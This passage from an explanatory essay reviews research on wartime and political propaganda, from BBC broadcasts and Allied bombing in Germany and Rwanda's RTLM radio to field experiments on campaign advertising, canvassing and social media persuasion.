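Their second method used the wind. A bomber that flies out with a tailwind has to fly home against it, and loses more time on the way back than it gained on the way out. Strong winds shortened the bombers' range, so on windy days the Allies tended to attack nearer cities. The economists used daily wind speeds to predict how many bombs each place would receive, and checked whether resistance rose in the months when the wind had led to more bombing. By this method, doubling the tonnage produced 4.8% more new cases. The estimates from all their methods range from 4.8% to 19%.

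The Gestapo, the secret police, may have arrested more people after a raid, but allowing for the number of arrests hardly changed the result. The economists also dated each case by when the resistance began, and an arrest followed in the same month in only 12.5% of cases. They found the same pattern between neighbourhoods of Berlin, where policing varied less than across the country. Future raids did not predict current resistance, but they would have if the Allies had been choosing restless cities to bomb. The increase lasted only for the month of the bombing. The data still include only resistance that the authorities discovered, and frightened or angry neighbours may have reported more of it after a raid.

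To measure the effect of radio, the economists calculated how well each place could receive the BBC's German broadcasts. Reception depended largely on hills and on distance from the transmitters, most of which were in south-east England. Germans could go to prison for listening and be executed for spreading what they heard, but millions tuned in. The BBC had earned their trust partly by reporting British defeats, sometimes before German radio announced them as victories.

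On its own, better reception made very little difference to resistance. An increase of one standard deviation raised resistance cases by 0.32%, and that estimate is statistically weak. But better reception greatly strengthened the effect of bombing. Doubling the bombs led to 8.3% more resistance in the places with the best reception and almost no increase in those with the worst. Adena and colleagues calculate that if reception across Germany had been one standard deviation better, the Allies could have dropped 25% fewer bombs and caused the same amount of resistance.

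The economists suggest that the bombs and the broadcasts confirmed each other. A German who only heard from London that the war was lost had just the enemy's word for it, and one who only saw a raid could take it for a local misfortune. Someone who heard the news and then saw hundreds of bombers overhead could check one against the other, and compare both with Nazi claims. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's findings in Germany fit this explanation, since people in places with better reception were more likely to call official German information biased. The economists present it as a conjecture, though, and cannot show that it is why the two worked together.

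### Bad news from home

The same economists also studied people more likely to support the regime. They followed 352 German fighter "aces", pilots who had shot down more than five aircraft, and recorded when the Allies first bombed each pilot's birthplace. The pilots averaged 1.9 victories a month. After the first raid on a pilot's birthplace, his monthly total fell by roughly 0.4 to 0.6. His chance of being killed, captured or badly wounded also fell, by between a quarter and more than 40%, which suggests he was taking fewer risks. Pilots stationed more than 750 km from their birthplaces showed the same decline, so disruption at their airfields can't explain it.

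These men saw the damage on leave, or read about it in letters and in the emergency postcards that bombed-out families sent to the front, as VoxEU describes. The news came from people they trusted, so no Allied propagandist had to persuade them. It need not have changed their politics, because a man worried about his family has reason to be careful whatever he thinks of Hitler.

This result may differ from Shils and Janowitz's account of stubborn infantry because low morale affected a pilot's conduct more quickly. A pilot decided alone how hard to press an attack, and no superior could watch him, while an infantryman had comrades beside him who would notice if he stopped fighting.

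### Why Germany had more resistance but no revolt

Resistance was extremely rare to begin with, so an increase of up to 19% meant few additional cases. Adena and colleagues counted 0.08 cases per million inhabitants in places that were out of range and never bombed, and 1.08 in places that were in range and bombed. The second rate is more than thirteen times the first, but the difference is one case per million people.

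If the highest estimate is right, every doubling of the bombs raised the number of cases by 19%. Doubling the whole campaign would then have added about 120 cases to the 640. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times as many bombs, would have brought the total to about 3,600, in a country of nearly 70 million people. The true numbers were higher because many resisters escaped detection, but this pattern does not resemble the sudden mass uprising that Douhet had predicted.

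Adena and colleagues, like Biddle, blame the Gestapo for this. The regime remembered the revolution of 1918 and had long since broken up every organised opposition network. Someone who hated the regime had reason to go out into the street only if they believed others would join in. The British could tell Germans they were losing, but had no network of rebels inside Germany to direct.

### How the BBC helped Italian partisans

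After Italy changed sides in September 1943, German troops occupied much of the country, and armed partisans fought them and their Italian fascist allies. The BBC's Italian service, Radio Londra, broadcast reliable news of the Allied advance and of the resistance, attacked the fascist regime, and passed coded messages to partisan brigades. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) describes a strategy of targeting people already inclined to resist, while also providing news for everyone else.

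Gagliarducci and colleagues used changes in sunspot activity to measure the effect of BBC broadcasts to Italy. Radio signals from Britain reached Italy by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, and sunspots change how well it reflects them, so reception varied from month to month for reasons unrelated to the war. The economists found that the BBC had a strong effect on political violence. It was important in coordinating the resistance, but they found no lasting effect on how motivated the population was to oppose the fascists.

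Few Italians could listen, which may explain the second result. Italy had about a million radio sets in 1944, whereas Germany had more than 16 million in 1943, and Adena and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference between the two countries. If so, we can't tell from the Italian study whether the broadcasts were unpersuasive or unheard. Coordination needs a much smaller audience, since one operator with a working set can receive orders for a whole brigade. It also did harm, because more partisan attacks led to more reprisals.

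The Italian partisans and the stragglers who surrendered to the loudspeakers on the way to the Rhine all received information about events that were really happening, had good reason to believe it, and could act on it immediately. Most German civilians had the information but no opportunity to act on it, and the soldiers whom the Soviets told by leaflet to overthrow Hitler had neither. Motivation also mattered, but in the clearest successes it came mainly from events or from what people already wanted, while the message supplied facts and instructions.

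### Leaflets over Japan

Some of the leaflets that American aircraft dropped on Japan in late July and early August 1945 listed cities that the Americans intended to bomb, and bombers attacked several of those cities within days. Readers could check the threat and respond by leaving. But the fire raids were already driving people out, so the effect of the leaflets alone is harder to assess.

One later leaflet drop had a clearer result. After the Emperor intervened on 9 August, Japan made a conditional offer to surrender, and its leaders argued over the American reply without telling the public. Early on 14 August American aircraft dropped leaflets over Tokyo with the text of the offer and the reply. Kido Koichi, the Emperor's closest adviser, saw a copy and feared that soldiers who read it would mount a coup. He went straight to the Emperor, who summoned his ministers that morning and told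 them to accept the Allied terms. The leaflet worked before most Japanese could have read it, because it alarmed an official who believed it and could act.

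## When propaganda had large effects

Allied leaflets and broadcasts in the Second World War came from an enemy, and the audience's own government was usually telling it the opposite. Propaganda has achieved more when it came from a country's own rulers or their allies. The best-measured cases are radio and schooling in Nazi Germany and a radio station that urged Rwandans to commit genocide. Researchers also measured the effect in Croatia of foreign broadcasts that were not meant for Croats. These cases are the strongest evidence against the view that propaganda barely affects populations.

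### German radio before and after January 1933

The Weimar Republic, the democracy that governed Germany until 1933, supervised radio closely and at first kept most politics off the air. Around 1929 it began broadcasting political news that favoured the government. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his party used the stations to campaign for the election of 5 March. Control of the radio changed within weeks, while the transmitters and most of the audience stayed the same.

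In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used this change to test how radio affected support for the Nazis. As in the study of the BBC's German broadcasts, the economists compared places by signal strength, which residents could not alter. Comparing radio owners with everyone else would have been misleading, because owners tended to be richer and more urban. But broadcasters put transmitters near big cities, so comparing signal strength is fair only between places that are otherwise similar.

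While the Weimar Republic ran the radio, Nazi support grew more slowly in places that could receive it. After the government changed, radio helped the Nazis during the campaign of early 1933. If places with good reception had been less friendly to the Nazis for some other reason, the original difference should have persisted. The reversal makes it much more likely that the broadcasts were responsible.

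Even so, anti-Nazi radio only slowed the Nazis, whose share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. Pro-Nazi radio did not win them a majority in March 1933, when they took 44% after a campaign in which their stormtroopers attacked opponents.

Once the dictatorship was in place, radio encouraged ordinary citizens to commit antisemitic acts and to denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that the broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had long been strong, and backfired where it had been weak.

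That pattern helps distinguish activation from conversion. Activation moves people to act on views they already hold, while conversion changes their views. A listener who already hated Jews and denounced a neighbour after hearing that the state approved is an example of activation. If the broadcasts had mainly converted people, they should have had the largest effect in tolerant towns, where there were the most people to convert, but they backfired there.

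### What Nazi schooling left behind

The Nazis could expect to convert children more easily than adults, because children had fewer settled views. They rewrote the whole school curriculum around race and made the Hitler Youth compulsory. Racial ideology took up 45 of the 105 pages in the Hitler Youth's official training handbook.

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looked for traces of this in a national survey that asked Germans about Jews in 1996 and 2006. It used about 5,300 respondents with German parents and grandparents, from 264 towns and cities. It counted respondents as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions. The questions asked whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their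 status as victims.

Among respondents born outside the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. Those born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, after adjusting for education and other personal characteristics. Older Germans were more antisemitic in general, so the gap shrinks to 3.9 points when the comparison includes only people born before 1950. Average views differed less. Across all seven questions, the 1930s group scored 0.35 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, where everyone else averaged 3.15.

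Comparing birth years cannot separate the effect of schooling from the effects of everything else that happened to the same children, such as bombing, flight, hunger and the loss of a father. The youngest were six when the war ended and had barely started school. Germans born in the 1920s spent more of their youth under the Nazis, and they too held more hostile views on average, but the men were no more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. They show that fewer men of that age survived in places with more antisemitic activity, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

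The better evidence for indoctrination comes from differences between towns. Voigtländer and Voth compared the modern survey with the votes won in German elections between 1890 and 1912 by parties whose programme was exclusively anti-Jewish. Their estimates imply that in towns where these parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were about 4 percentage points more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Where the parties had won 10% of the vote, the gap was about 8 points. Schooling that built on what parents and neighbours already believed would produce that pattern, but wartime hardship alone would not obviously do so.

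Voigtländer and Voth also found that the gap was no larger in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members. By elimination, they conclude that schools and youth organisations probably caused most of it. Every German child went through the same system, so there is no group without it to compare. Their result is compatible with the finding that radio encouraged denunciations, because that finding concerns what adults did at the time, while theirs concerns what people who had been children then still believed half a century later.

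This case comes closest to conversion, although many of the children had no earlier view to convert from. The success was also limited, given that the regime controlled their education for up to twelve years. When surveyed, about nine in ten of those born in the 1930s did not meet the definition of a committed antisemite. By then they had spent most of their lives in a country that taught the opposite, and some may have hidden their views. Nobody had asked them the same questions in 1945, so we can't calculate how much of the original effect lasted. Some of the effect may have passed to their children, since people born after 1945 were also more antisemitic in the towns where the 1930s group was most extreme.

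### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994, after someone shot down the Rwandan president's plane, extremists from the Hutu majority seized power. In just over three months, soldiers, militias and civilians murdered at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Hutu extremists had set up a radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), in 1993. Its presenters called Tutsi "cockroaches", demanded their extermination and described killing them as self-defence. An international tribunal later found the station's founders guilty of inciting genocide.

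Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused. The station had two transmitters, and Rwanda is so hilly that one village could receive it clearly while the next could not. He used engineering software to predict reception in each 90-metre square of land. He then compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and allowed for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to stand in the way. To measure violence, he counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted in each of 1,065 villages.

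Full reception raised the number of people prosecuted by 62–69% compared with no reception. RTLM covered only part of the country, so its effect on the national total was much smaller:

| | People prosecuted | Number attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militias and other organised groups | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| Ordinary civilians | 433,000 | 28,000 | 6.5% |
| Total | 510,000 | 51,000 | 10% |

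Of the 22,000 militia cases, the broadcasts caused only about 6,000 in the villages that received them. The other 16,000 were spillovers, meaning that reception in one village increased violence in others within about 10 km. This could have happened because, as perpetrators described in interviews, militiamen arrived by vehicle from surrounding areas, led the larger attacks and pressured local men to join. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spillover among ordinary civilians. His militia estimate is imprecise, and the true spillover could be as little as a quarter of his central figure.

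Court records are an imperfect measure of violence, but the most obvious problem would make RTLM's effect look too small, because fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone where more Tutsi died. Yanagizawa-Drott also tested reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, and found no effect on violence. This suggests that the content of RTLM's broadcasts mattered, not just access to a radio.

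### How much the Rwandan station mattered

Many writers have claimed an effect much larger than a tenth. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, compared radio there to the voice of God. The political scientist Scott Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, argues that the evidence does not support such claims. The genocide was nationwide, but the radio station RTLM probably did not reach the whole country, and less than 10% of Rwandans owned a radio. Attacks sometimes followed broadcasts that named a person or a place, but the tribunal's judgment lists about ten examples, and even twenty times as many would be a tiny fraction of the attacks.

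Straus also compared four guesses at the station's range with the dates on which killing began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's communes. None of the guesses matched the dates well, and violence started early in many places that RTLM probably did not reach. This is good evidence that the station did not set off the genocide everywhere. It has less bearing on Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, which is about how many people took part rather than when they started.

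Some of Straus's information about the station's reach was poor. He relied on testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west, was the weaker of the two. Yanagizawa-Drott obtained specifications from the government's broadcasting office that put it at 1,000 watts, ten times the power of the transmitter in the capital. He also cites a census in which radio ownership averaged 34% across the communes he studied. That may be compatible with Straus's 10% if one figure counts households and the other counts people.

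Gordon Danning raised a different objection in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, an article publicised by FIRE, an American free-speech group with an interest in the answer. He pointed out that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could hear RTLM, not who listened. If few people in those villages listened, the station is less likely to have changed so much. But a small audience would not by itself explain why villages on either side of a hill differed, and it could still matter if it included the men who organised the attacks. Most of the more than 200 perpetrators Straus interviewed said that radio was not the main reason they took part, but it seems to have spurred on some hardliners, who then recruited others face to face.

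Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. If RTLM caused a tenth of participation, nine-tenths would have happened without it, which fits what Straus calls a "marginal but real impact". He still described the effects as marginal and conditional in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence* (2019), five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's study. But a tenth of participation is about 51,000 perpetrators. If deaths rose in the same proportion, which Yanagizawa-Drott admits is speculative, the station caused about 50,000 deaths.

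It is also unclear how much of this was persuasion. RTLM's presenters told Hutu listeners that the new government would not punish them for killing Tutsi or taking their property, and that it would treat anyone who refused as an accomplice of the enemy. Listeners had good reason to believe the threat, because militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide. A man who joined an attack after hearing this may already have hated Tutsi, wanted a neighbour's cattle, or feared for his life. The first case would be activation and the last coercion, and we can't distinguish them using the court records.

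### Serbian radio in Croatia

Croats and Serbs fought a war in the early 1990s as Yugoslavia broke up. About a decade after the war, people in Croatian villages near the border could pick up Serbian public radio, which made its programmes for Serbs in Serbia. Many Croats listened, mostly for the non-political content, and also heard Serbian nationalism.

*Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov et al., 2014) compared Croatian villages that could receive Serbian radio with those that could not. Extreme Croatian nationalist parties won more votes in villages with reception, and graffiti insulting Serbs was more common there. In the paper's laboratory experiment, exposure to Serbian radio also made Croats more hostile to Serbs. The broadcasters had not been trying to influence Croats.

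An earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2012), describes the new voters as people who switched from a moderate nationalist party. They were therefore already nationalists before they heard the broadcasts, which seem to have hardened their views. Measuring only how many people heard the campaign's message would not have shown that it was driving them away.

### Which conditions recur

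In Germany and Rwanda, the propagandists controlled the channel they used. A group has a media monopoly when it controls the channels people rely on and rivals cannot answer through them. Under competition, people regularly hear the other side. Most places fall in between. Weimar governments had a monopoly on radio, but parties and newspapers competed fiercely elsewhere, which may be why radio slowed the Nazis without stopping them. A state or company that controlled a widely used AI assistant might be in a similar position.

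Rwanda had at least 30 independent newspapers, but many villagers could not read them. On the morning after the president's death, the state radio station played classical music while RTLM reported the news. Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM's effect was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was 6 percentage points higher. He thinks this is because people who could read had other sources to compare with the radio, but education could also have made them more critical of what they heard.

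In the Croatian case, broadcasts changed how people voted even though the broadcaster had no monopoly, but the change went against the broadcaster's own side. In the other cases, the propagandists got more of what they wanted and had at least one important channel to themselves.

The evidence is strongest for the role of existing prejudice, which was present in all four cases. Both German studies compare places that had more of it with places that had less. Propaganda gained supporters most easily where many people already half agreed with it. Children in the 1930s also absorbed more antisemitism where their elders had voted for it, so the effect was not only to activate prejudice that adults already held.

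The evidence on youth comes only from the study of Nazi schooling. That study is also the only one to find an effect lasting half a century, but none of the others followed people for nearly as long. In Nazi Germany and Rwanda, force accompanied the propaganda, and people could see that the authorities would reward obedience and punish resistance. Force was absent in Croatia, and Weimar radio did not depend on it.

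Researchers chose to study these cases partly because of the atrocities that surrounded them, so the conditions the cases share may be just as common where propaganda failed. The Nazi regime had the same control of radio, schools and police when it told Germans they would win the war, but most eventually stopped believing it. They could check that claim against the bombers overhead and the news from London. A German child born in the 1930s had far less chance to check what the school taught about Jews, whom the regime was driving out of the country and then murdering.

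## What "minimal effects" means in media and campaign research

Researchers have mostly found that media and campaigns convert few people in democratic elections, a result known as "minimal effects". In most of these elections, people hear from several parties, get news from rival outlets, and already know roughly which side they are on. The evidence is about persuasion under those conditions, though people sometimes quote it as proof that mass persuasion doesn't work.

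### How the idea arose

After 1918 many people believed that propaganda had helped decide the First World War. German nationalists blamed Allied leaflets for their army's collapse, and Americans learned that some of the wartime atrocity stories they had heard were false. In 1927 the political scientist Harold Lasswell called propaganda "one of the most powerful instrumentalities in the modern world", though he also warned against extravagant estimates of its influence. Few scholars thought the media simply injected opinions into a passive audience, but textbooks later called the period's belief in powerful propaganda the "hypodermic needle" theory.

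The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues studied how the 1940 presidential campaign between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie affected voters. They interviewed the same panel of 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, up to seven times between May and November, so they could see who changed. In *The People's Choice* (1944) they reported that only about 8% of the panel had switched from one party to the other. About half had kept the preference they started with. Another 14% were activated rather than converted, meaning that they had been undecided and came round to the party that their religion, income and place of residence already predicted.

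Lazarsfeld's team found that voters mostly read and listened to their own party's material, a habit called selective exposure. The undecided voters, whom the campaigns most wanted to reach, paid the least attention. Voters also judged what they heard by what they already believed. Those who changed their minds often credited a conversation with someone they knew. The team suggested that ideas pass from the media to a few attentive "opinion leaders" and from them to everyone else.

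This was one county in one election, and most voters already had a view of a president seeking a third term. The study also had no comparison group of people the campaign had not reached. But in 1960 Joseph Klapper reviewed the previous two decades of research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* and reached a similar conclusion. He wrote that the media usually reinforce opinions and seldom convert people, because prior beliefs, selective exposure and personal contacts get in the way. He expected larger effects where these were missing, for example on new issues.

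Selective exposure still exists, but it is far from complete. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Facebook's ranking system and people's choice of friends both contribute to this pattern, so avoidance of opposing views explains it only partly.

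Personal influence also shows up in modern data. In a 2010 experiment on 61 million Facebook users, researchers randomly varied who saw a message encouraging them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* estimates that the message directly produced about 60,000 extra voters, and that another 280,000 people voted because a close friend had received it. This too was activation, because the message did not tell anyone whom to vote for.

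### Experiments on campaign contact

Lazarsfeld could only observe a campaign, but later researchers persuaded real campaigns to choose at random whom they contacted. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 existing US field experiments with nine new studies.

For their own studies, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. Voters first filled in an online survey on many subjects, so that they would not connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then made the case for a candidate to some of the voters who answered the door, and talked to the others about something unrelated. Both groups then took another survey. Two of the nine studies had no random assignment and compared how opinions changed among voters who did and did not get a visit.

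The existing experiments gave these averages:

| Contest and timing | Average effect on support (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Party primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
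| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 percentage points means a campaign near a general election wins over about one in 800 of the voters it contacts. With the new canvassing studies included, the average effect of personal contact near an election was 0.58 points, still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Kalla and Broockman point to party labels to explain the small effects. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have heard most of what a canvasser could tell them, and nearly all of them vote by the party label on the ballot. Primaries and ballot measures can be fiercely contested too, but they have no party label to guide the voter. The common explanation that the two sides cancel each other out can't account for these results, because a rival campaign did not know which voters were in which group and so could not direct its response only at those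 who had been contacted.

*What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports one possible way around this. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find which kinds of voter responded, then concentrated on those voters. In one state, this produced an estimated 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, but that estimate comes from comparisons without random assignment. Across two states and two races, the average effect in those comparisons was only about 1 percentage point and could easily be zero.

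### Experiments on advertising

A small average effect could hide large effects for some advertisements or viewers. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested this by repeating an experiment in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants saw either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then answered questions about the candidates. In total, the 59 experiments tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people.

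On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intentions was not statistically significant. If half the viewers already supported the candidate, 0.7 points is a persuasion rate of roughly 1.5%. The participants had just watched the advertisement because researchers asked them to, whereas many people at home would have looked away.

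The effects hardly varied. Attacks worked about as well as positive advertisements, and Republicans, Democrats and independents responded similarly. A few weekly results looked impressive. The largest was 0.43 points on the five-point scale, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. But with 59 experiments, a few will look impressive by chance. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only those results, other scholars might have invented theories to explain why those advertisements had worked.

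### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

An experiment that shows people a single advertisement can't measure the effect of a whole campaign. During the 2020 election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change what consenting users saw for weeks at a time. Meta could not block publication of the results.

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Meta removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds for the last six weeks before the election. Facebook users whose feeds were unchanged saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of Donald Trump. The results ruled out an effect on opinions of Trump larger than 0.024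 standard deviations.

The result for votes was less precise. Seeing the advertisements increased a party's lead among its own supporters by an estimated 2 votes per 100 people, with a confidence interval from just below zero to about 4. (A voter who switches sides changes the lead by two votes.) Campaigns showed the advertisements mainly to their own supporters, and used 46% of the presidential ones to ask for donations and 26% to persuade. So the experiment is better evidence about how campaigns used Facebook in 2020 than about the most that advertising there could achieve.

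Nyhan and colleagues tested the fear that social media surround people with those who agree with them. For three months, they reduced the share of like-minded content in some users' feeds from about 54% to 36%. Among the 23,377 participants, this had no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, so a change of up to 3 points would still be possible on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25.

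In another of the studies, people stopped using Facebook or Instagram before the election. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) reports that this reduced political participation, mainly online. People who stopped using Facebook also knew less about general news and may have believed less misinformation. A further experiment, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, looked at reshared posts and found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

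All of these experiments changed only the participants' feeds. A participant who saw no political advertisements still had friends, journalists and politicians who used the same platforms, so the experiments can't show how American politics would differ if Facebook had never existed. They also took place at the end of a bitter election, when few people were still making up their minds.

### Russian accounts and voter suppression in 2016

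The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans on social media, ran the best-known online influence operation before AI could write convincing posts. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated that the agency's posts could have reached 32 million American Twitter users in the eight months before the 2016 election. They surveyed 1,496 users during the campaign and collected the posts in those users' feeds.

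The Russian posts reached many people, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% for 98%. Strong Republicans, who mostly supported Trump already, had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

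Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between this exposure and changes in people's opinions, polarisation or votes. Their central estimate was that the posts changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. But nobody assigned the posts at random, and 1% of this sample is only about 15 people. The study is good evidence that the operation reached few persuadable voters, but we can't infer much from it about how heavy exposure would affect one.

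*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) found an effect on a different outcome, whether people voted. The researchers recorded the Facebook advertisements that volunteers saw in the six weeks before the same election, and matched the volunteers to official voting records. They looked for advertisements that could discourage voting, for example by urging a boycott or giving false instructions. None of the sponsors of these advertisements had reported their campaigns to the authorities, and some turned out to be Russian. People who saw the advertisements were 1.86 percentage points less likely to vote than similar people who did not see them. Among non-white voters in mostly non-white counties of closely contested states, the gap was about 17 points.

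Kim and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed this drop in turnout because they assumed people had seen whatever was in their feeds and averaged over the whole population. Kim and colleagues adjusted for 35 characteristics, including past voting, but the advertisers may still have targeted people who were already less likely to vote. The difference in turnout was also not statistically significant when they compared the targets with people who had seen only other political advertisements, or with people who had seen none. Their estimate of 4.7 million lost votes nationally is about 1.86% of all American adults, so it would be correct only if every adult had seen the advertisements.

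These two studies don't necessarily conflict. Persuading a half-hearted supporter to stay at home may be easier than persuading an opponent to change sides, and a campaign aimed at a small group could have an effect that is too small to detect in a national average. But confirming the large figures for the targeted groups would require a randomised test, which would be hard to justify ethically.

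### How long effects last

The durability of an effect is the share of it that remains after a stated time. In general elections it has often been close to zero by election day, as two of the older experiments and Working America's canvassing show:

| Message | Effect at first (percentage points) | Effect later (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements, months before a general election | 5.4 | −0.2 |
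| Mail in state legislative elections | 3.0 | −0.7 |
| Canvassing in a Washington State special election, 2015 | 6 | 2 |
| Canvassing in Philadelphia's Democratic mayoral primary, 2015 | 11 | 9 |

None of the later figures is statistically different from zero. The Philadelphia estimate is too uncertain to show that the effect lasted, but it is consistent with persuasion lasting longer where voters can't rely on party labels.

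Effects on policy opinions can last longer. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025), Baum, Berinsky and colleagues showed people short items from Fox News, a conservative channel, or MSNBC, a liberal one, and compared them with people who saw something non-political. In one experiment, a Fox article against legalising marijuana made readers more conservative on the issue, and the effect was still present two weeks later. An MSNBC article in favour had no clear effect at any point.

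In the other two experiments, participants chose which of nine companies the government should break up. People who watched an MSNBC video in favour of break-ups chose 0.49 more companies than the comparison group straight afterwards and 0.23 more a week later, so about 47% of the effect remained. A Fox video against break-ups lowered the number by 0.31 at first and 0.11 a week later, though the later effect could be zero. A written Fox item lost almost all of its effect within the week. Only 38% of participants returned after a week in the text experiment and 54% in the video experiment, though dropping out did not seem to depend on which item they had seen.

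Earlier research is similarly mixed. Baum and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which effects fell by about half over ten days and then held steady for up to a month. They also cite several studies in which effects disappeared quickly. Effects seem to fade fastest when people soon hear more about the subject from other sources.

### What repetition and wording add

Advertisers repeat themselves because they expect the effects to add up. Baum and colleagues tried to test this by giving some people a partisan article in each of two weeks and others only in the second. They found little sign that two articles did more than one, but their estimates were very imprecise, and they calculated that a reliable test would need an unrealistic number of participants. Of two earlier experiments they cite, one found that a second exposure had a further but smaller effect, and the other found that it had none.

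Design choices, such as whether to tell a story or use humour, usually make only a small difference to how persuasive a message is. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviews 1,149 studies that compared two versions of a message, covering 30 such choices. The better version was typically more persuasive by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10.

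The results were also so inconsistent that, for 28 of the 30 choices, a new study could plausibly find the usually weaker version more persuasive. One exception was the amount of evidence, as messages with more of it were consistently more persuasive. Two-sided messages were no more persuasive on average than one-sided ones, although the US Army's wartime experiment had found them more persuasive to men who initially disagreed. Specifying the audience or the circumstances did little to make the effects larger or more predictable.

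O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that their review does not show that persuasion fails. If two versions of a message both persuade many people, the difference between them will still be small.

### What the finding covers

The evidence for minimal effects concerns how many people a message converts on average, usually over days or weeks, when they can also hear rival messages. It is strongest for American general elections, where nearly all voters have a party label to rely on. It doesn't rule out activation, large effects on small groups, or changes that build up over years. It also doesn't apply where a government controls the media, as in Nazi Germany.

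Critics have argued since the 1970s that the media matter mainly by influencing which issues people think about, an effect called agenda-setting. In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, ranked issues in almost the same order of importance as the news did. Journalists may have been following the public's concerns. But in an experiment published in 2017, Gary King and colleagues persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects in randomly chosen weeks. Over a week, the stories increased discussion of those subjects on Twitter by about 63% of a normal day's volume. That effect is much larger than any effect on votes in the campaign experiments. The critics are therefore right that a study of conversion can miss important effects, although people may discuss an issue more without changing sides on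 it.

Klapper's expectation about new issues has also held up. The effect of 3.2 percentage points on ballot measures implies a persuasion rate of roughly 6% if half the voters already agreed. About half of the estimates behind that effect come from a single study of mailings. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left leaflets about a State Supreme Court race in which the ballot showed no party labels. Support for the candidate they favoured rose by roughly 9 points, with a wide margin of error. Persuasion is easier when people know little about the choice and have no party to follow, but even then most people did not change their minds.

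A small effect can still decide a close election. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Alexander Coppock said that the effects of advertising "could make the difference between winning and losing". Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 by 0.77 percentage points. If an advertisement seen by every voter there had moved 0.7% of them from Trump to Hillary Clinton, the margin would have shifted by 1.4 points and she would have won the state, even though more than 99% of voters would not have changed their votes. This assumes that the effect lasted until election day and that Trump's own advertisements did not offset it.

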